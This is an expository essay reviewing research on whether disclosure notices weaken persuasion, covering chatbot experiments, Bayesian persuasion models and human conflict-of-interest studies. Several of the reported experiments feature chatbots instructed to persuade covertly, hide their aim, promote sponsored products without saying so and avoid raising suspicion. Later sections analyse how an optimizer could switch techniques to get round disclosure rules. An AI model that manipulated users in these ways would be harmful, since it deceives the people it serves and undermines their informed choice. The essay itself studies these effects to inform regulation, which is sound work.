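Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure in one experiment. They ran it in July 2026, the week before an EU requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults each chatted with an OpenAI model about one of 60 policy issues. The chat lasted two to six rounds, and the researchers presented it as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the model to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to tell them that it was trying to persuade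 them.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The control group saw no notice. The identity group saw a card that had the EU's "AI generated" badge and stated that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on the card's page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

The intent group saw the same card with additional information. A highlighted box began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would argue for. The card also warned participants that the chatbot would not admit to persuading them, quoted the opening of the chatbot's instructions, and explained that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions.

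Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, 13.1 points in the identity group and 6.3 points in the intent group. After adjusting for people's initial views and the issue they discussed, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the identity label changed this increase by 0.06 points and that the full card reduced it by 6.77 points.

Before collecting data, the researchers planned an equivalence test for the label that would treat any change smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. That threshold is fairly generous, since a label could remove 29% of the persuasive effect and still pass. But the data were precise enough to support a tighter limit of 2.1 points, or about a sixth of the effect.

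The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In all three groups, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the control group even remembered a label they had never seen. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled readers didn't know that an AI had written their message, and telling people made no difference in that study either. People who find an argument convincing may not care much whether a machine produced it.

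#### How much influence remained

Measured from people's initial attitudes, the retained share is 13.1/12.6, or about 1.04, for the identity label and 6.3/12.6, or 0.5, for the full card. With the adjusted estimates, the shares are 1.0 and 0.46. Based on the confidence interval for the full card's effect, its retained share is between roughly 0.27 and 0.65.

This baseline assumes that people's answers would have stayed the same without the conversation. The experiment didn't test this assumption, because no group chatted about something unrelated. If people had moved 2 points towards the policy just because the researchers asked them twice, the raw retained share for the full card would be 4.3/10.6, or about 0.41. After reading that a chatbot was trying to change their minds, some people in the intent group may also have reported less change than they felt, in order to look independent. If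 so, the true retained share would be higher.

Only 79.1% of the intent group correctly recalled the disclosure card, while 97.8% of the identity group recalled their label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the card reduced persuasion by 8.57 points among people who recalled it because they had seen it. If these people would otherwise have moved by the identity group's average of 13.1 points, their retained share was about 0.35.

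The server that ran the chatbot never received data on which group a participant was in, so it used the same instructions with everyone. This is a strength of the experiment, because it means the notice caused the difference. But it limits what a regulator can infer, since a real campaign would know the notice was on the screen and could change its chatbot's instructions in response.

### Did people recognise the persuasion?

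Persuasion knowledge is the obvious explanation for the card's effect. The intent group scored 0.71 points higher on it than the identity group, on a seven-point scale. The intent group also reported 0.49 points more counterarguing, and their messages support this. About 15.5% of them used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", roughly twice the rate in either of the other groups.

They didn't get noticeably angrier. Anger stayed near the bottom of its scale in every group, and the difference between the intent and identity groups was not significant. They also didn't withdraw from the conversation, since they wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0). This looks more like scrutiny than reactance.

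The control group already had a fair amount of persuasion knowledge, averaging about 4.6 out of 7, and the card raised this only to about 5.2. So small an increase in general awareness seems unlikely to have halved the chatbot's effect by itself. The card may have worked partly by making a vague suspicion definite, or by revealing that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. People in the intent group did feel slightly more deceived.

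Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate these possibilities because they tested the intent, the method and the concealment order together. They also measured persuasion knowledge and counterarguing after people had given their final opinions, so someone whose opinion had barely changed might have remembered arguing back more than they did. The researchers claim only that the pattern is consistent with persuasion knowledge as the mechanism.

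The experiment also does not establish that people ended up with better opinions. The chatbot relied on factual claims, so anyone who discounted everything it wrote would have discounted the true claims along with the false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments and other institutions might use such chatbots to inform people, and that disclosure would weaken their effect too.

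### Warned that a chatbot is selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that disclosure made much less difference when people were shopping. They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average.

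Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% of them chose one. Others used a chatbot that listed a sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally, and 26.8% of them chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote sponsored books without saying so, the figure rose to 61.2%. Results were similar across five models from five companies.

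In the disclosed version, participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a fall of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

The retained share depends only slightly on the baseline here. Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion added 34.4 points without disclosure and 28.7 with it, for a retained share of 0.83. With the search page as the baseline it would be 0.85, and with the 20% that people would reach by picking at random it would be 0.86. The confidence interval for the difference, before correction for multiple comparisons, allows a fall of up to 12.6 points, so the retained share could be as low as about 0.63. (The researchers ran the disclosed version about two weeks after the undisclosed one, with new participants, so the comparison isn't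 fully randomised.)

Most people didn't notice the steering. When asked whether they had seen any bias in the recommendations, 22.3% of those who had talked to the undisclosed persuader said yes, compared with 39.9% of those who got the warning and labels. However, this question doesn't measure how many people saw the labels, because someone who sees "Sponsored" beside a book may think of it as advertising rather than bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them with what the chatbot was writing.

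The chatbot's methods make this plausible. It praised the sponsored books, but it also described the others flatly or added caveats to them. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this faint praise. The label drew attention to the sponsored book, and a wary reader could discount the chatbot's enthusiasm for it. But nothing on the screen disclosed that the chatbot was also talking down the alternatives, so she had no reason to think better of them than their descriptions suggested.

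#### Hiding costs more than disclosing

In a further version, the researchers told the chatbot to avoid raising suspicion. Fewer participants reported bias (14.6%), but fewer also chose a sponsored book (40.7%). Relative to the neutral chatbot, this version had about 40% of the undisclosed persuader's effect, while the labelled one had 83%.

In this experiment, the open sales pitch sold far more than the hidden one, partly because the chatbot that hid its pitch had to treat the books more evenly. Its instructions required descriptions of similar length, and it wrote fewer obvious put-downs of unsponsored books. An honest label might therefore benefit sellers, since it makes hiding the pitch unnecessary.

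### Keeping the book after finding out

Salvi and colleagues also asked each participant to choose between keeping the book and taking a $1 bonus. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Version | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% |
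| Undisclosed persuader | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuader with warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Secretive persuader | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people who chose under persuasion were about as likely to keep their books as everyone else, and most still kept them after the explanation. But there wasn't much conviction in any group, since the books cost $7.40 on average and more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to their book.

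The fall of about 5 points also looks larger when only the people who had a book to give up are counted. Of the roughly 152 people who kept a book they had chosen with the undisclosed persuader, 26 (about 17%) switched to the dollar. Another 5 people switched from the dollar to a book. Some of the 152 had chosen an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider. If sponsored books were as common among the 152 as in the whole group, and all 26 switchers had one, about 28% of the people with a sponsored book gave it up.

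We can't conclude that the others endorsed the influence. A reader who learns that a chatbot pushed a novel can resent the pitch and still want the book, because the pitch doesn't make the novel worse. Her response to the offer reflects her judgment of the result, whereas several endorsement tests are about the process. Her response is still better evidence than Martin's approval of his new taste in television, because a few minutes of sales talk probably left her standards for judging books intact.

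After the explanation, people who had seen the warning and labels gave up their books at almost the same rate as those who hadn't. If the labels had made the influence clear, the explanation should have surprised them less. Salvi and colleagues infer that the explanation told them something the labels had not. However, it also described the whole experiment as a study of manipulation, which might have put anyone off keeping their book.

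### Warnings about bias, targeting and sensors

Several experiments have used warnings about other kinds of AI influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied writing assistants that suggested text favouring one side of a social issue. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, even when they were warned about the bias before or after writing. Carrella and colleagues (2025) warned people that political advertisements were tailored to their personalities. The warnings didn't remove the advantage that tailoring gave the advertisements.

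Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, studied a more intrusive kind of tailoring. Each of 24 people held four conversations in a virtual-reality headset with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the four, the chatbot adjusted its arguments using data on their heart rate and pupil size. After the second conversation, the experimenter told them that the chatbot would now read these signals.

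Before people knew about the sensors, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the sensor data than when it didn't. After they were told, this gap was only 0.33 points and their ratings were lower overall, but the conversations changed their attitudes about as much as before. Knowing about the sensors may have affected people's opinion of the chatbot more than its influence on them. The evidence for this is thin, because a study of 24 people is too small to rule out a substantial difference in attitude change, and the announcement always came halfway through, when people might also have been getting tired or bored. Wei and colleagues therefore don't attribute the lower ratings to the disclosure.

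General advice may still help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two preregistered studies of an intervention that, unlike Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card, didn't depend on showing people a particular chatbot's instructions.

### Why one notice worked better than another

The main results are easier to compare as retained shares. The ranges below are rough 95% intervals that exclude error in the baseline and the undisclosed effect.

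| Experiment | What people learned | Baseline | Retained share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Own earlier attitude | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | Own earlier attitude | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Also its aim, method and instructions | Own earlier attitude | 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.65 |
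| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, and which ones | Neutral chatbot | 0.83 | 0.63 to 1.03 |

The last two ranges barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But the results are closer than "halved persuasion" and "no significant effect" make them sound, because the shopping experiment is compatible with persuasion falling by about a third.

New information alone can't explain the gap. The full card told people things they didn't know, but so did the shopping warning, since few people noticed the promotion without it. It may matter more whether the information gives people a reason to discount what they read. Learning that the writer had orders to support one side gives them a reason, because it suggests that the writer left out the evidence for the other, whereas an argument is no weaker because an AI wrote it.

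Another possibility is that the experiments measured different things. People can move an attitude slider by any amount, but they have to choose one book. Suppose a reader would rate the sponsored novel 6 out of 10 and a rival 6.5, and the chatbot's praise raises the sponsored one to 8. If a warning halves that increase, she rates it 7 and still picks it. So people's belief in the chatbot could have fallen by much more than a retained share of 0.83 for choices suggests.

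The stakes also differed. A reader who suspects a sales pitch for a well-reviewed novel may decide she would enjoy the book anyway. People might be more careful with a political opinion or an expensive purchase. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings concerned social and political attitudes and still didn't work, which suggests the subject matter isn't decisive.

The remaining explanation, the content of the notice, seems the most promising. Most of the warnings that failed were general. They told people that a system might be biased or would promote something, but people had to work out for themselves how this affected what they were reading. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew the exact position the chatbot would defend and had read its instructions, so they could check each message against those instructions as it arrived.

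Salvi and colleagues' chatbot was also told about its label, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's was not told about the card. The labelled chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, but otherwise it used nearly the same techniques as the unlabelled one. Adaptation to the label therefore probably explains little of the difference.

A better test would vary the notice while keeping the task the same. Shoppers could read the chatbot's real instructions, which told it to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products". People discussing politics could get a vague warning that the chatbot may be persuasive. If the instructions protected the shoppers and the warning didn't protect the people discussing politics, the difference would probably be due to the content of the notice.

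### Repeated and false notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the card may lose its effect as people get used to it. Their participants saw it once and had to wait ten seconds before continuing. Somebody who sees a similar card on every shopping site and customer-service page might soon click past it. On the other hand, participants had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, while a person at home could read the card and close the window, so the experiment doesn't measure any protection that people would get by refusing to talk.

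They also tested only one model and one style of persuasion, on issues they chose because earlier research found people's views on them fairly easy to change. The card's estimated effect was negative for all 60 issues, which suggests it wasn't limited to a few unusual topics. The effect could still be smaller for a chatbot that relied on friendship or flattery, since readers can look for gaps in a factual argument more easily than they can discount a feeling.

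A more serious limitation is that the card was true. A real campaign would write its own card, and readers couldn't check it against the chatbot's instructions. Wei and colleagues' experiment shows how little people can verify for themselves. Participants heard an announcement that the chatbot would receive data from the sensors, but in half of the conversations that followed, it received none.

Campaigns would have a motive to lie about their instructions. The landlord in Steffel and colleagues' study gained some goodwill by explaining his default, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable after reading the full card and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign that disclosed its instructions honestly would therefore lose about half of its persuasive effect and damage its reputation. It could avoid both by publishing milder instructions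 than the ones it used. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

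## How a fully open persuader can still move a rational audience

Auditing could stop a campaign from publishing false instructions, but even an honest and complete disclosure may not protect people who understand it perfectly. Experiments can't easily test this, because real people skim notices and get tired. Economists have studied it with a mathematical model in which the audience makes no mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can announce exactly what he is doing, report the results truthfully, and still get a perfectly rational person to do what he wants much more often than she would if she knew all the facts.

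Bayesian persuasion is named after Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and he considers only audiences who understand how the information came about. His definition excludes guilt trips, flattery and anything else that doesn't work by informing people.

### The prosecutor's test

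A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both of them start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%.

He can't lie about the evidence, but he can choose how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He tells the judge what he has chosen, and the law requires him to report whatever he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the whole investigation as a single test that either flags the defendant or doesn't. The best test for the prosecutor flags everyone who is guilty and 3 in 7 of those who are innocent. With 100 such defendants, it works like this:

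1. 30 defendants are guilty, and the test flags all of them.
2. 70 are innocent, and the test flags 3 in 7 of them, which is also 30.
3. The judge therefore sees 60 flagged defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. When she sees a flag, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%.
4. She convicts all 60.
5. The 40 defendants without a flag are certainly innocent, so she acquits them.

At exactly 50%, the judge would be equally willing to convict or acquit, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. The result depends little on this assumption. If the test flagged 29 innocent people instead of 30, the chance of guilt after a flag would be 30/59, or about 51%. The judge would then prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would lose only one conviction.

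| Per 100 defendants | No evidence | The prosecutor's test | A perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people convicted | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total convictions | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

A perfect test would make the judge certain that the guilty defendants were guilty, but she doesn't need to be certain to convict. The prosecutor therefore chooses a test that groups the guilty with as many innocent people as possible without pushing the chance of guilt in that group below 50%. He loses no convictions by clearing the other 40, because she would have acquitted them anyway.

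### What openness guarantees

The judge already knows the equivalent of everything a shop could disclose beside its ticked box. She knows who chose the test, what he wants, how the test works, why he chose it and how many extra convictions it produces. Telling her again wouldn't help, because she has already taken it into account. A flag from a perfect test would raise her belief in the defendant's guilt to 100%, but a flag from this test raises it only to 50%. She is right to discount it, yet the outcome still serves the prosecutor.

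Openness does limit what he can achieve. If the judge understands the test, her beliefs after seeing the result must average out to the belief she started with, because if she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Here she ends up at 50% in 60 cases out of 100 and at 0% in the other 40, which averages 30%.

This sets a limit on convictions. Let p be the probability that she convicts. Her belief is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 when she acquits, so:

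0.3 ≥ 0.5 × p + 0 × (1 − p)

p ≤ 0.3/0.5 = 0.6

If the judge understands the test, the prosecutor can get at most 60% of defendants convicted. He could do better by misleading her. If she wrongly believed that the test never flags innocent people, he could use one that flags everybody, and she would convict every defendant. If he disclosed how that test works, she would convict nobody, but he could then switch to the test that flags 3 in 7 innocent people and still get 60% convicted.

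The maximum share of cases in which the judge convicts is her initial belief in guilt divided by the certainty she requires. If she required 90% certainty, she would convict in at most 0.3/0.9 of cases, or 33%, and the test could flag only about 3 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. A stricter standard would therefore protect innocent defendants in a way that further disclosure couldn't. But a judge who thinks both mistakes are equally bad has no reason to insist on 90% once a flag has raised her belief in guilt to 50%, so she would have to commit to the stricter standard before the prosecutor chose his test. *Information Bargaining* (2025) similarly argues that the persuader's advantage comes partly from making the first proposal and partly from having private information. Its evidence comes from games played by two AI reasoning models.

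The duty to report truthfully helps the prosecutor. If he could report a flag whatever the test found, he would always report one, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everybody. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that no other way of communicating with such an audience would serve the persuader better. They also point to real rules that make a persuader's reports credible. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling anyone. Making a chatbot's disclosures binding and open to audit, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend, would expose lies, but it could also make an honest but selective persuader more convincing.

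### Does the prosecutor manipulate the judge?

The prosecutor hides nothing, so under the hidden-influence account he does not manipulate the judge. Nor does he under Noggle's 1996 account, which requires a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of some ideal, because the judge's beliefs are exactly what the evidence supports. She also gets 70 out of 100 verdicts right, the same number as without the test, so by her own standards he has left her no worse off.

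Kamenica and Gentzkow describe their persuader as intent on "manipulating her action for his own benefit", though they use the word only in passing. Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence gives a better reason for calling this manipulation. The prosecutor has to give the judge some reason to convict, because nothing else moves her. But he prefers this test to a perfect one because it is less informative, and he would use a completely uninformative test if that produced more convictions.

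The result of an endorsement test depends on the alternative used for comparison, as it did with Ruth's pension. If the alternative is no evidence, the judge has no reason to object. If it is a perfect test that the prosecutor could have ordered, she would surely object, because his choice leads her to give 30 more wrong verdicts.

The prosecutor does not seem to manipulate the judge, because it is hard to identify any mistake he gets her to make. The more serious complaint is that he controls which evidence exists, and 30 innocent people go to prison as a result. Disclosure to the judge can't fix this, since she already knows. Requiring him to order the more accurate test could, and so could letting the defence order its own.

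### Supplying the interpretation

The prosecutor and the judge agree about what a flag means, but in many real arguments people agree on the facts and disagree about how to interpret them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who can't add to the facts but can offer an explanation of them. The audience starts with its own explanation and switches to the persuader's if, given what it already believed, the new explanation makes the known facts at least as likely as the old one did.

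In one of their examples, Pat thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in a fund if he thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being good. One fund had high returns last year. Pat assumes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year, so he would expect high returns 35% of the time (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25). The chance that this fund is good is 0.15/0.35, or 43%, so he doesn't invest.

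A broker who wants the sale tells Pat that good funds always have high returns, while only 18.75% of bad ones do. Her explanation also makes high returns 35% likely, so he accepts it. He now puts the chance that the fund is good at 0.2/0.35, or 57%, and invests.

The broker can't get Pat to believe just anything. If she said that high returns prove a fund is good, that would imply high returns occur only 20% of the time, and Pat's own explanation would fit the facts better. In general, her explanation has to make the facts at least as likely as his does. The highest probability she can get him to assign to a claim is therefore his initial probability for it divided by the probability that his own explanation gave the facts.

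This limit is much looser than the one on the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs had to average 30% because she interpreted every possible result in the same, correct way. The broker can see what happened and then choose an explanation to suit it. The limit is weakest when the facts are surprising, since the audience's own explanation then fits them badly.

Suppose the only evidence in a trial is whether the defendant looked nervous when the police arrested him, and that half of guilty people and half of innocent people look nervous. The evidence is then worthless. The judge knows this, but she will switch to any explanation that fits the evidence better.

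- If the defendant looked nervous, the prosecutor says that guilty people always do and that only 3 in 10 innocent people do. This makes nervousness 51% likely (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), which slightly beats the true explanation's 50%. The judge now puts the chance of guilt at 0.3/0.51, or 59%.
- If the defendant looked calm, the prosecutor says that guilty people always stay calm and that only 3 in 10 innocent people do. The judge again arrives at 59%.

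She convicts every time, although the evidence told her nothing and no test she understood could have got the prosecutor beyond 60%.

#### Would it help to hear both stories?

Making the prosecutor disclose what he would have said if the defendant had behaved differently might not be a sufficient remedy. Aina (2024) shows why in *Tailored Stories*. She imagines a politician who, before an election, tells voters that the system is fair and also spreads a theory that it is rigged. Voters who expect him to win can explain a victory with the first story and a defeat with the second, so either result makes them more confident that he is the rightful winner.

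The same thing can happen in court if the judge hears both of the prosecutor's stories before the arrest and afterwards adopts whichever fits better. She still convicts every time. If she gave the two stories equal weight instead, they would cancel out and she would stay at 30%. Disclosure protects her only if she weighs the stories equally.

So this audience isn't fully rational. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people ignore the persuader's freedom to choose an explanation after seeing the facts, and don't discount his explanation because he is biased. They also consider more sceptical people, who require an explanation to fit the facts better when they know the persuader is biased. A persuader can still mislead these people, and their scepticism tends to make them respond less to good evidence.

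Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested these ideas in an experiment. Investors saw ten years of successes and failures for an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive at some point, and estimated its chance of success under the new chief executive. Advisers offered them a story about when the change had happened and how well the company had done before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor was optimistic, and some earned more if the investor was pessimistic.

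These stories moved investors' estimates even when investors knew the adviser had no extra information. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the process that had produced the results, 49% chose the adviser's story. Barron and Fries tried three interventions, but none moved the average investor closer to the truth.

Competition between persuaders helps in some ways. Barron and Fries found that advisers made less biased claims when they faced a rival story that fitted the facts better. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that if the prosecution and defence can both offer any explanation they like, a juror gives the verdict she would have given without the disputed evidence. That would save the nervous defendant from conviction, since the judge initially put the probability of guilt at 30%, but it would also cancel out evidence that really points to guilt.

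### Language models as persuaders

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) put language models into these games. They trained a small model to persuade another model, rewarding it when the other model's opinion moved in the intended direction. Training made the small model significantly more persuasive, to a level comparable with much larger models. Cheng and You describe this as influence through selective information, without deception.

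Unlike in the prosecutor's case, the receiving model in their training saw the persuader's message but no announced rule for what the persuader would reveal, so the results don't show how well an open persuader would do. They also provide little evidence about people, because the 45 human participants judged whether the receiving model's decisions were reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade them. In some of this research, the audience is a model instructed to be rational. For example, a prompt in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tells the model playing the audience to apply Bayes' rule and always choose the best action.

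The persuader in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) is more open, because it explains during the conversation how its messages depend on the facts. A chatbot that did this would disclose how it selects its evidence. But the persuader makes no binding commitment in advance, whereas the prosecutor had to stick to the test he described, so the judge could rely on his description.

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, combine the two kinds of persuasion. They use language models to search for wordings, such as advertising slogans, that change what people believe before any evidence arrives, and then calculate the best way to release the evidence. The effect can be large even if the change in belief is small. Suppose the prosecutor's opening speech raised the judge's initial belief that a defendant was guilty from 30% to 40%, although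 only 30% of defendants were guilty. He could then use a test that flagged two-thirds of innocent people, describe it to her accurately, and get convictions in about 77% of cases. She would think half the people she convicted were guilty, when only 39% were.

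## Influencers that adapt to a disclosure rule

The prosecutor who had to disclose a useless test could switch to a more informative one and still get most of the convictions he wanted. Other influencers can also change their message if they know a notice will accompany it. Psychologists have studied this with human advisers who had a conflict of interest, meaning they stood to gain from giving bad advice.

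### Advice about a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked 147 students to estimate the value of six jars of coins. Some students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were listeners, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion. Listeners earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, reports the experiment in full.

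In one group, advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the listener guessed too high. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type just below the advice disclosed how the adviser was paid.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
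| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict gave estimates about $3 above their own private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict went about $7 above. Listeners who read the disclosure trusted the advice less, going $6.02 below it on average, compared with $3.35 in the undisclosed group. But this extra discount of $2.67 was too small to offset the extra $4 or so that advisers had added.

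The same figures suggest what would have happened if the advisers had been unable to react. If their suggestions had stayed at $20.16 and listeners who read the note had still gone $6.02 below them, the listeners would have answered $14.14, almost exactly what people answered when there was no conflict. The retained share would have been about zero. If listeners had instead discounted by the same percentage, it would have been about 0.36. With advisers free to react, it was 3.93/2.60, or about 1.5.

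This calculation is rough, because the difference between the listeners' estimates in the two conflict groups could easily be due to chance (p = .19). The increases in the advisers' exaggeration and in the listeners' errors are better supported. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average estimate of listeners who read the note was almost exactly right. Students generally underestimated the jars, and the inflated advice happened to correct this. These listeners still did worse because their individual guesses were more scattered.

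A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which students could judge fairly well. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 when it was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that listeners again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

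Loewenstein, Cain and Sah give two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned (moral licensing). In a follow-up study, participants did judge biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

Moral licensing probably matters less for an optimizer, because software that already searches for whatever sells most has no scruples that disclosure could remove. Strategic exaggeration is closer to what an optimizer would do, although the best strategy may sometimes be to exaggerate less. In another follow-up, a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice after disclosure because they expected informed listeners to reject anything too extreme. An optimizer could test both approaches and keep whichever sells more.

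### When disclosure adds pressure

Disclosure can also help an adviser whose advice stays the same. In the first experiment of Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), members of the public chose between two dice lotteries. The prizes in lottery A were plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. But some advisers could win a prize only if the person they advised chose lottery B. About half of these advisers disclosed in writing that it was in their interest for the other person to choose B.

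The share who chose B rose from 42% without disclosure to 76% with it. Only 7% chose B when advisers had no conflict, so the conflict added 35 points without disclosure and 69 with it, which makes the retained share 69/35, or about 2. Advisers recommended B at similar rates, 77% without disclosure and 88% with it, and that difference could be chance.

People who had read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. They had to choose in front of the adviser, and they now knew that the adviser would lose a prize if they chose A. When the researchers raised the value of the prizes, disclosure had an even larger effect, increasing the share who chose B from 30% to 75%. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people also worried that rejecting advice after a disclosure would signal distrust of the adviser.

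The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In a third experiment, 75% chose B when the adviser disclosed it, compared with 53% when the researchers disclosed it privately. Letting people decide in private or change their minds later also reduced the pressure. A shopper alone with a web page already decides in private, so this kind of pressure may be weaker there. It could return if the disclosure came from a chatbot that the shopper thought of as a friend.

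### When advisers can avoid the conflict

Disclosure has worked much better when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help other people guess the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers could not refuse the conflict, disclosure backfired as it had with the coins. Their advice was 29 dots too high on average without disclosure and 92 dots too high with it.

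In the next experiment, advisers chose between a payment for accuracy and a larger payment for getting the person they advised to guess far too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the larger payment, but only 33% did when they knew they would have to disclose it. The advice improved, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a final experiment, advisers could decide whether to disclose, and the people they advised were told if they had declined. Voluntary disclosure under these conditions worked about as well as compulsory disclosure.

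A company might not respond like these advisers. Most of those who refused the conflict in the second experiment gave ethical reasons, and refusing cost them money on average. A company that optimises for profit would give up a conflict of interest only if disclosing it cost more than the conflict earned. Disclosure may cost some companies that much, for instance if customers would leave a paid financial adviser who admitted to taking commissions.

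Professional norms may matter too. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure typically reduced bias among real financial and medical advisers, whose professions emphasise putting clients first. Among volunteers playing advisers, it tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that disclosure had no effect.

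Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments favourable to disclosure often made dishonesty too easy to identify. In one, the system punished advisers who had given bad advice if the listener asked it to, so listeners didn't have to recognise bad advice themselves. In others, advisers knew the right answer almost exactly, so anyone who strayed from it was plainly lying. Cain ran the original coin-jar experiments and so has a stake in the dispute, but the objection is a good one. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug can usually give a plausible reason for doing so, and a chatbot can give one for recommending almost any product.

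Companies have also adapted to disclosure laws. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes research on American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. After the 2012 federal law, average payments hardly changed, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In Massachusetts, however, a disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug.

### The optimizer's choice

An optimizer under a disclosure rule should choose the technique with the largest effect after disclosure. Suppose a campaign has three techniques for getting people to support a policy. The figures below are invented and give each technique's effect in points on a 100-point scale.

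| Technique | Undisclosed effect | Retained share | Disclosed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the policy while posing as a neutral adviser | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Telling a moving story | 10 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Repeating the message until people give in | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Without the rule, the campaign poses as a neutral adviser and moves people 12 points. A researcher tests that technique with and without a disclosure notice and finds that the notice halves its effect. But once the rule applies, the campaign switches to repetition and moves people 9 points, so the rule reduces its influence by 25% rather than the 50% the test suggested.

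The same reasoning applies to any set of techniques. If a technique has an effect *e* when undisclosed and retains a share *r* of it under the rule, an influencer that can choose freely will have an effect equal to the largest *e* × *r* in the set. This is at least as large as the value for its old favourite, which it could keep using. A test of the old favourite therefore gives the most protection the notice could provide, and the actual protection is lower if another technique works better under the rule.

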